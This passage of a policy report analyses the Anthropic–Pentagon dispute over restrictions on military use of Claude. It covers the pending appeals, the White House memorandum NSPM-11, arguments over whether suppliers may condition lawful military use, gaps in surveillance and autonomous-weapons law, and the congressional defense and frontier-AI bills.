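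The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court turns down most such petitions. The exclusion remains in force because the court never suspended it.

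The other case has moved less. On April 2, the government appealed Lin's temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Lin's final judgment has since replaced the temporary order, so any serious challenge now has to address that judgment. Bot Mutiny cites WIRED's expectation that appeals of the two rulings could last for years.

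Civilian agencies may therefore use Claude, while the Pentagon and its contractors may not use it for Pentagon work. However, news reports in the spring indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. Lin cited these reports when she questioned whether officials believed their own warnings.

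By September most of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Claude, and officials expected to move the rest by October. If they kept to that schedule, Claude was doing little or no classified work for the military by December, except perhaps where an agency had special permission. Eight other companies had agreements to supply the classified networks by then. No court has ordered the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic again, and a win for Anthropic on appeal might not change that.

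## Who may limit the lawful military use of a commercial model

The judges in Anthropic's two cases had to decide what two statutes allow, not who in a democracy should set limits on an army's use of a company's model. Some people would leave that to elected officials alone, some would let suppliers set their own terms of sale, and some want Congress to write the limits into law. They often argue about different things because a supplier can limit its customer in three quite different ways.

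### Refusing, conditioning and interfering

A company can refuse to sell its product, sell it with conditions, or interfere with it after delivery by disabling, degrading or secretly changing it. These three actions leave civilians with very different choices, though people call all of them a "veto".

| Act | Example | What civilians can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusing to sell** | Google's withdrawal from Project Maven | Buy elsewhere, build the product, or compel the sale under a law |
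| **Attaching conditions** | Anthropic's two prohibitions | Bargain, buy a second model for the excluded uses, or walk away |
| **Interfering after delivery** | A supplier that shuts off a model during an operation | Very little until they find a replacement |

A supplier weakens civilian control if it takes a decision away from civilians, but not if it only makes that decision more expensive or difficult. Expensive steel, for example, makes a navy harder to build without weakening civilian control of it. Elected leaders often have to accept expense, delay, weaker equipment or public argument as a result of their decisions.

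A company that refuses to sell its model to the military makes a policy harder to carry out, but it can block the policy only if no one else can supply a suitable model. Even then, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them ahead of others. The law is unsettled on whether a president could use the act to make a company retrain a model.

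Contract conditions also discourage prohibited uses, sometimes by making the government pay damages. A company that sues over a broken federal contract can usually win money but not an order that makes the government stop. A defense secretary who thought a prohibited use was vital could therefore break the contract and let the Treasury pay, though he would probably lose the supplier afterward. Paying damages would not remove a refusal that engineers have trained into the model. If the supplier discloses that refusal before the sale, the Pentagon can test for it and choose another model. If it doesn't, officers may discover the refusal in the middle of an operation, which is hardly better for them than interference by the supplier.

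A company that interferes with the military's use of its model takes the decision away from the government until a replacement arrives. If the company gives six months' warning before withdrawing the model, it has in effect declined to renew a contract, but a withdrawal without warning could end an operation. Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea was formally a refusal to provide a new service, but Ukraine had no alternative, so the refusal still took the decision away from its government.

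### Only elected government may decide

In its June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security (NSPM-11), the White House attributed public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process. A supplier's limit comes from outside that chain. Civilian leaders' right to make military decisions, even wrong ones, means little if a contractor can forbid the decisions it considers wrong.

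This argument holds even if Anthropic's limits are wise. A company with large sales in China might forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan. Another might refuse to support any operation its founder considered immoral. People who welcome Anthropic's prohibitions because they agree with them would have to accept these too, or explain why only some companies' consciences count. There is also a practical problem, because if each of the eight companies on the classified networks had two prohibitions of its own, planners would have to follow up to 16 private rules on top of the rules of engagement, and the rules for a task would change whenever they switched models.

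Risa Brooks observed that generals who resign in protest make a policy politically harder to pursue, and a supplier that refuses in public does the same. But her objection to such resignations depends on a general's duty to serve civilians, and a company has no such duty until it signs a contract.

NSPM-11 most clearly targets interference with fielded systems. Its ban on any capability to disable or alter them does not cover a contract clause restricting use, because such a clause doesn't give a company that capability. But if the lawyers at Crowell & Moring are right, the memorandum's order to end contracts also covers companies that merely attach conditions. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year. They must report each one to the president's advisers on national security and on science and technology within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress.

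The argument that elected officials should control military decisions is convincing against interference by a company, because no elected official can answer for an operation that a company may end at will. It is less convincing against conditions that the Pentagon can reject before signing, since a government that can buy elsewhere still makes the decision. It also gives no reason to punish the company. Brianna Rosen, in the Oxford commentary *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, notes that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or reopened the competition. Either would have kept the decision in civilian hands with much less harm to everyone.

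### No missile maker chooses targets

Supporters of the Pentagon's position can point to the arms industry. The company that builds a missile doesn't tell the Air Force what to hit, and the public would be appalled if it tried. They can argue that knowing how to build a missile or a language model gives nobody authority over its use.

Missile makers do state their products' limits. A manual gives the missile's range, the temperatures it tolerates and the weather in which its seeker fails. Anthropic's warning that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably is a limit of this kind. But a desperate commander may ignore the manual and fire in a storm at his own risk. The equivalent for Claude would be a warning and a disclaimer of liability, which would leave the choice with civilians. Anthropic went further and prohibited the use. Its limit on surveillance has no counterpart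 in a missile manual, because the company feared that Claude would succeed at surveillance.

AI companies also sell mainly to civilian customers, and commercial sellers commonly set conditions on how their products are used. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) gives the examples of bans on use in certain countries or industries, or by children. A buyer who dislikes the terms can look for another seller.

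Drug companies offer a closer precedent, since they have long limited a lawful use of force by the state. In 2016 Pfizer announced controls to keep its drugs out of executions. The death penalty stayed lawful, and state governments looked for other drugs and methods. Alabama executed a prisoner with nitrogen gas in January 2024. In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine repeatedly postponed executions because he could not get the drugs, and in 2020 he said legislators would have to choose another method before the state could resume.

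Pfizer and its competitors made lethal injection so hard to carry out in Ohio that elected officials had to decide again whether to have a death penalty, though the companies did not make that decision themselves. Defenders of suppliers' rights can reasonably say this burdened the state's policy but left the choice with officials, while a governor who wanted executions on schedule would have called it a veto, especially since most of the manufacturers took the same position. An army at war has less time than Ohio did, so if every AI company refused at once, they would come much closer to taking the decision away from elected officials.

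### The supplier may set its terms

Amodei claimed only that a company may decline to sell its product for two purposes if it says so in advance. He never claimed authority over military operations.

The first argument for letting a developer limit military use is that it has seen the model fail in ways the customer hasn't. Setting a condition conveys that warning forcefully, because the company gives up revenue to do it. If the company states the condition before signing, civilians can also plan around it.

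Newsday (2026) reported that 22 former high-ranking military officials, including former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, supported the company by asking a federal court to block the designation. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight With the Pentagon*, their brief appealed to the idea of a military grounded in the rule of law. The former secretaries had exercised civilian control over a service, so their support makes it harder to present the dispute as civilians against a company.

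The retired officers' signatures on the brief are more awkward. Many who share Huntington's view that officers should stay out of politics apply it to retired generals too, because the public may hear them as the voice of the military. But these officers put their view to a judge, who was free to reject it, and that is milder pressure than campaigning against a sitting secretary. Their signatures are evidence that experienced people disliked the designation, but weak evidence of what serving officers think.

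Two groups that supported Anthropic in court defended a supplier's freedom to set conditions and the buyer's freedom to reject them. Neither had to argue that suppliers should control military operations. Former judges wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic," according to KVIA. Former national security officials, whose brief the Society for the Rule of Law quotes, accepted that the government might prefer a different product. They objected to punishing the company for its beliefs and invoked the constitutional ban on punishment without a judicial process.

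Anthropic's knowledge of its product supports only one of its two limits. Its engineers are well placed to judge whether Claude can tell a bus from a troop carrier, but they have no special insight into how much surveillance a free country should permit. For the surveillance limit, the company relies on any seller's freedom to turn down work, which gives its opinion no more weight than anyone else's.

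Conditions are also a poor way to protect the public. A company can drop them when its leaders or its finances change, as Google did with its ban on weapons work. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, so its prohibitions relied on the Pentagon's honesty. Negotiators can also overlook people they don't have in mind. Rosen points out that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners, although allied governments have worried about American surveillance since Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

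### How much "lawful" rules out

An "any lawful use" clause sets a weak limit, because existing law does little to restrict autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. No federal statute forbids weapons that select their own targets. Rosen stresses that Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, is Pentagon policy, so a defense secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to take feasible precautions, but it sets no acceptable error rate. If a weapon mistakes 2 percent of buses for troop carriers, Pentagon lawyers have to judge whether that rate is low enough.

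Surveillance law leaves a different kind of gap when the government buys data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's phone location history from the phone company. But companies also sell location data collected by apps. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it bought such data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for it. The agency said it had allowed searches of the U.S. location data five times in two and a half years.

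Five searches hardly amount to mass surveillance, but one reason there were so few is the labor they required. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to reconstruct one person's month from purchased records. Doing this for 100,000 people would take 100 analysts about a year, or 200,000 hours in total. Enough copies of a language model could do it in a day. If buying and searching one person's data is lawful, a lawyer could argue that doing the same for all 100,000 is lawful too, because Congress never had to forbid searches on a scale that was impractical. This is the best support for Anthropic's claim that AI makes possible things that lawmakers did not foresee.

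The executive branch is usually the first to interpret what the law allows, and often the only one. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that waterboarding and other harsh interrogation methods were lawful. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would have permitted a model to help plan such interrogations until the department withdrew its advice. Courts can correct the executive only if someone can sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge a surveillance program because they had not shown that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. They had no way to show this because the program was secret.

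NSPM-11 forbids the use of American AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance," but it also states that it creates no right enforceable in court. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the memorandum of paying lip service to civil liberties. Such limits can also be short-lived, because a president can rescind a predecessor's memorandum. NSPM-11 rescinded President Joe Biden's memorandum on the same subject and the associated guidance. That guidance, from October 2024, had barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, and from removing humans from decisions on nuclear weapons.

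The word "lawful" still excludes some uses. Officers must refuse plainly illegal orders, officials can go to prison for some kinds of illegal surveillance, and inspectors general can investigate. Gaps in the law also do not show that a supplier should fill them. Anthropic's view of what the law ought to forbid binds the public no more than Hegseth's view of what it allows, and Hegseth at least answers to an elected president. The clause's one advantage for democracy is that its meaning changes with the law. If Congress banned a use, the ban would immediately apply under every "any lawful use" contract, without renegotiation.

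### The case for a statute

Chatham House observes that contract negotiators, rather than legislatures or international bodies, are making the most consequential decisions about military AI, including whether systems may kill without human oversight. By contrast, it says, countries govern nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research through binding, though imperfect, treaties. Rosen reaches a similar conclusion from the OpenAI agreement, whose safeguards the two sides negotiated hurriedly, in private and without congressional oversight.

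*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of NSPM-11 by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the dispute left open whether the lab, the executive, the courts or Congress may set the limits, and he favors Congress. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped run the West Point experiment, finds that the memo continues more of Biden's policy than the rhetoric suggests. But he adds that a system of human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

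A statute covers more than a contract. Anthropic's prohibitions covered only its own models, and the Pentagon replaced those within months. A law would cover every supplier, the software that ties their models together, and anything the government built for itself. It would also bind the next president until Congress repealed it. A statute would limit what a defense secretary may decide, but the decision would stay under civilian control because elected civilians in Congress would set the limit.

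Interrogation policy shows that Congress can make a president's limit harder to reverse. In 2009 President Barack Obama ordered interrogators to follow the Army's field manual, which excludes waterboarding. His successor could have revoked the order in a day. In 2015 Congress put the rule into the annual defense act and required regular reviews of the manual. Donald Trump had campaigned on bringing waterboarding back, but he would have needed Congress to change the law.

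A statute can still fail if its wording is vague. The Arms Control Association points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment," the central phrase of Directive 3000.09, has never had a clear definition. If Congress copied the phrase into law, the Pentagon would go on deciding what it meant. Detailed rules avoid this problem but may soon be out of date. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) suggests giving them an expiry date one or two years away, so that Congress has to review them. Presidents of both parties have also signed defense bills while objecting that certain sections intruded on their powers as commander in chief.

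Legislation might also leave the original dispute unresolved. If Congress banned five military uses of AI, a supplier could still want to exclude a sixth, and someone would have to decide whether the Pentagon may punish it for that. In March 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to a Defense Production Act bill that would have protected companies from blacklisting for refusing high-risk uses. According to Nextgov/FCW's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026), a House committee rejected the amendment along party lines. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, called it out of place and said House members "haven't even figured out what to do on artificial intelligence."

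### What Congress has enacted

Congress legislates on military AI mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill it passes every year. Its recent provisions on autonomous weapons give it information, and leave the limits to the Pentagon:

- The act for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09.
- The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
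- The act for fiscal 2026 requires written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives the directive's review. The notice must be unclassified, although it may have a classified annex, and must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

The Pentagon notifies Congress of each decision after making it. The notices can still influence a secretary, who knows he will have to explain a waiver to the committees that write his budget. But Basumallik and colleagues identify a loophole in the law, which requires no further notice if a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

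The 2026 act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. One requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses, but the method isn't due until June 2027, and the assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028. By comparison, the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in little more than six months. The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, so a chatbot that thousands of clerks use to write memos would qualify, but a program that ranks targets for 40 planners would not.

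Another provision required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to prepare for much more capable AI and consider what limits the Pentagon will need to keep people in charge and prevent misuse. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, but it received no staff or budget of its own. By the end of June 2026, three months after the setup deadline, the Pentagon had published nothing to show that the committee existed.

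The act's rules on the security of AI systems come closer to a real constraint. The Pentagon must weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks, and impose the resulting standards on contractors. But Hegseth had already declared in his January memorandum that the risk of moving too slowly was greater than the risk of imperfect alignment, so Congress will need to find out whether the Pentagon made the comparison the act requires.

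### The defense bill for 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed the first detailed statutory rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association reports that systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, switch to manual control if something failed, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a record of failures and near misses. The committee would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would have gone further and barred AI from choosing nuclear targets.

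The draft also addresses the subject of Anthropic's other prohibition. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association finds this language less specific than the language in competing Democratic bills. Vague terms would again leave the executive branch to decide what they cover.

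Republicans on the committee accepted most of this text, which came largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and partly from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. Small Wars Journal reports that Kelly's language would effectively override the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 that Trump had ordered days earlier. The committee approved the whole bill 18 to 9, with Kelly voting against it because of its $1.15 trillion price. The agreement on regulation is notable, but the same draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

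The House committee wrote a shorter version that defers more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures that identify the commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. But it would also extend the existing directive to mission planning, out of concern about AI that generates target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change." The House text could bring under review the kind of ranking that dropped the coastal battery in the earlier example, and the Senate's record-keeping rule would help investigators find out why.

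Both sets of rules depend on people to enforce them. The Senate draft assigns the Pentagon's operational test office to check that autonomous weapons work under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. That office has lost about half its civilian positions, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

The bill then stalled for reasons largely unrelated to AI. On July 14 a Senate motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. MeriTalk reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, objected to the president's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's total cost. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

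A new text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), appeared on December 8. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. One section concerns the test office's annual reports, which the Pentagon had removed from its website. The bill was not yet law on that date, and the Senate committee's rules for autonomous weapons will bind the Pentagon only if the version that both chambers pass and the president signs includes them.

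### The frontier AI bills

Members of Congress have also proposed broader laws on the most capable AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

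These bills mainly concern whether a model is safe enough to release. They would not settle whether the Pentagon may use a released model to choose targets or search Americans' data, so they could not replace the rules in the defense bill.

Requiring government approval for new AI models could weaken suppliers' bargaining position with the Pentagon. A company that needed the Commerce Department's approval for its next model might hesitate to refuse the Defense Department's terms for the current one, even if the administration made no threat, because both departments answer to the same president. Congress could reduce this danger by writing narrow criteria for approval and letting companies appeal to a court.

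The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Liability gives a company a financial reason to forbid uses for which its model is unreliable. If the rule covered military customers, a supplier that accepted "any lawful use" could have to pay for failures in uses it could not exclude. Congress would then have to choose between letting suppliers attach conditions and making the government pay for failures in the uses it insists on.
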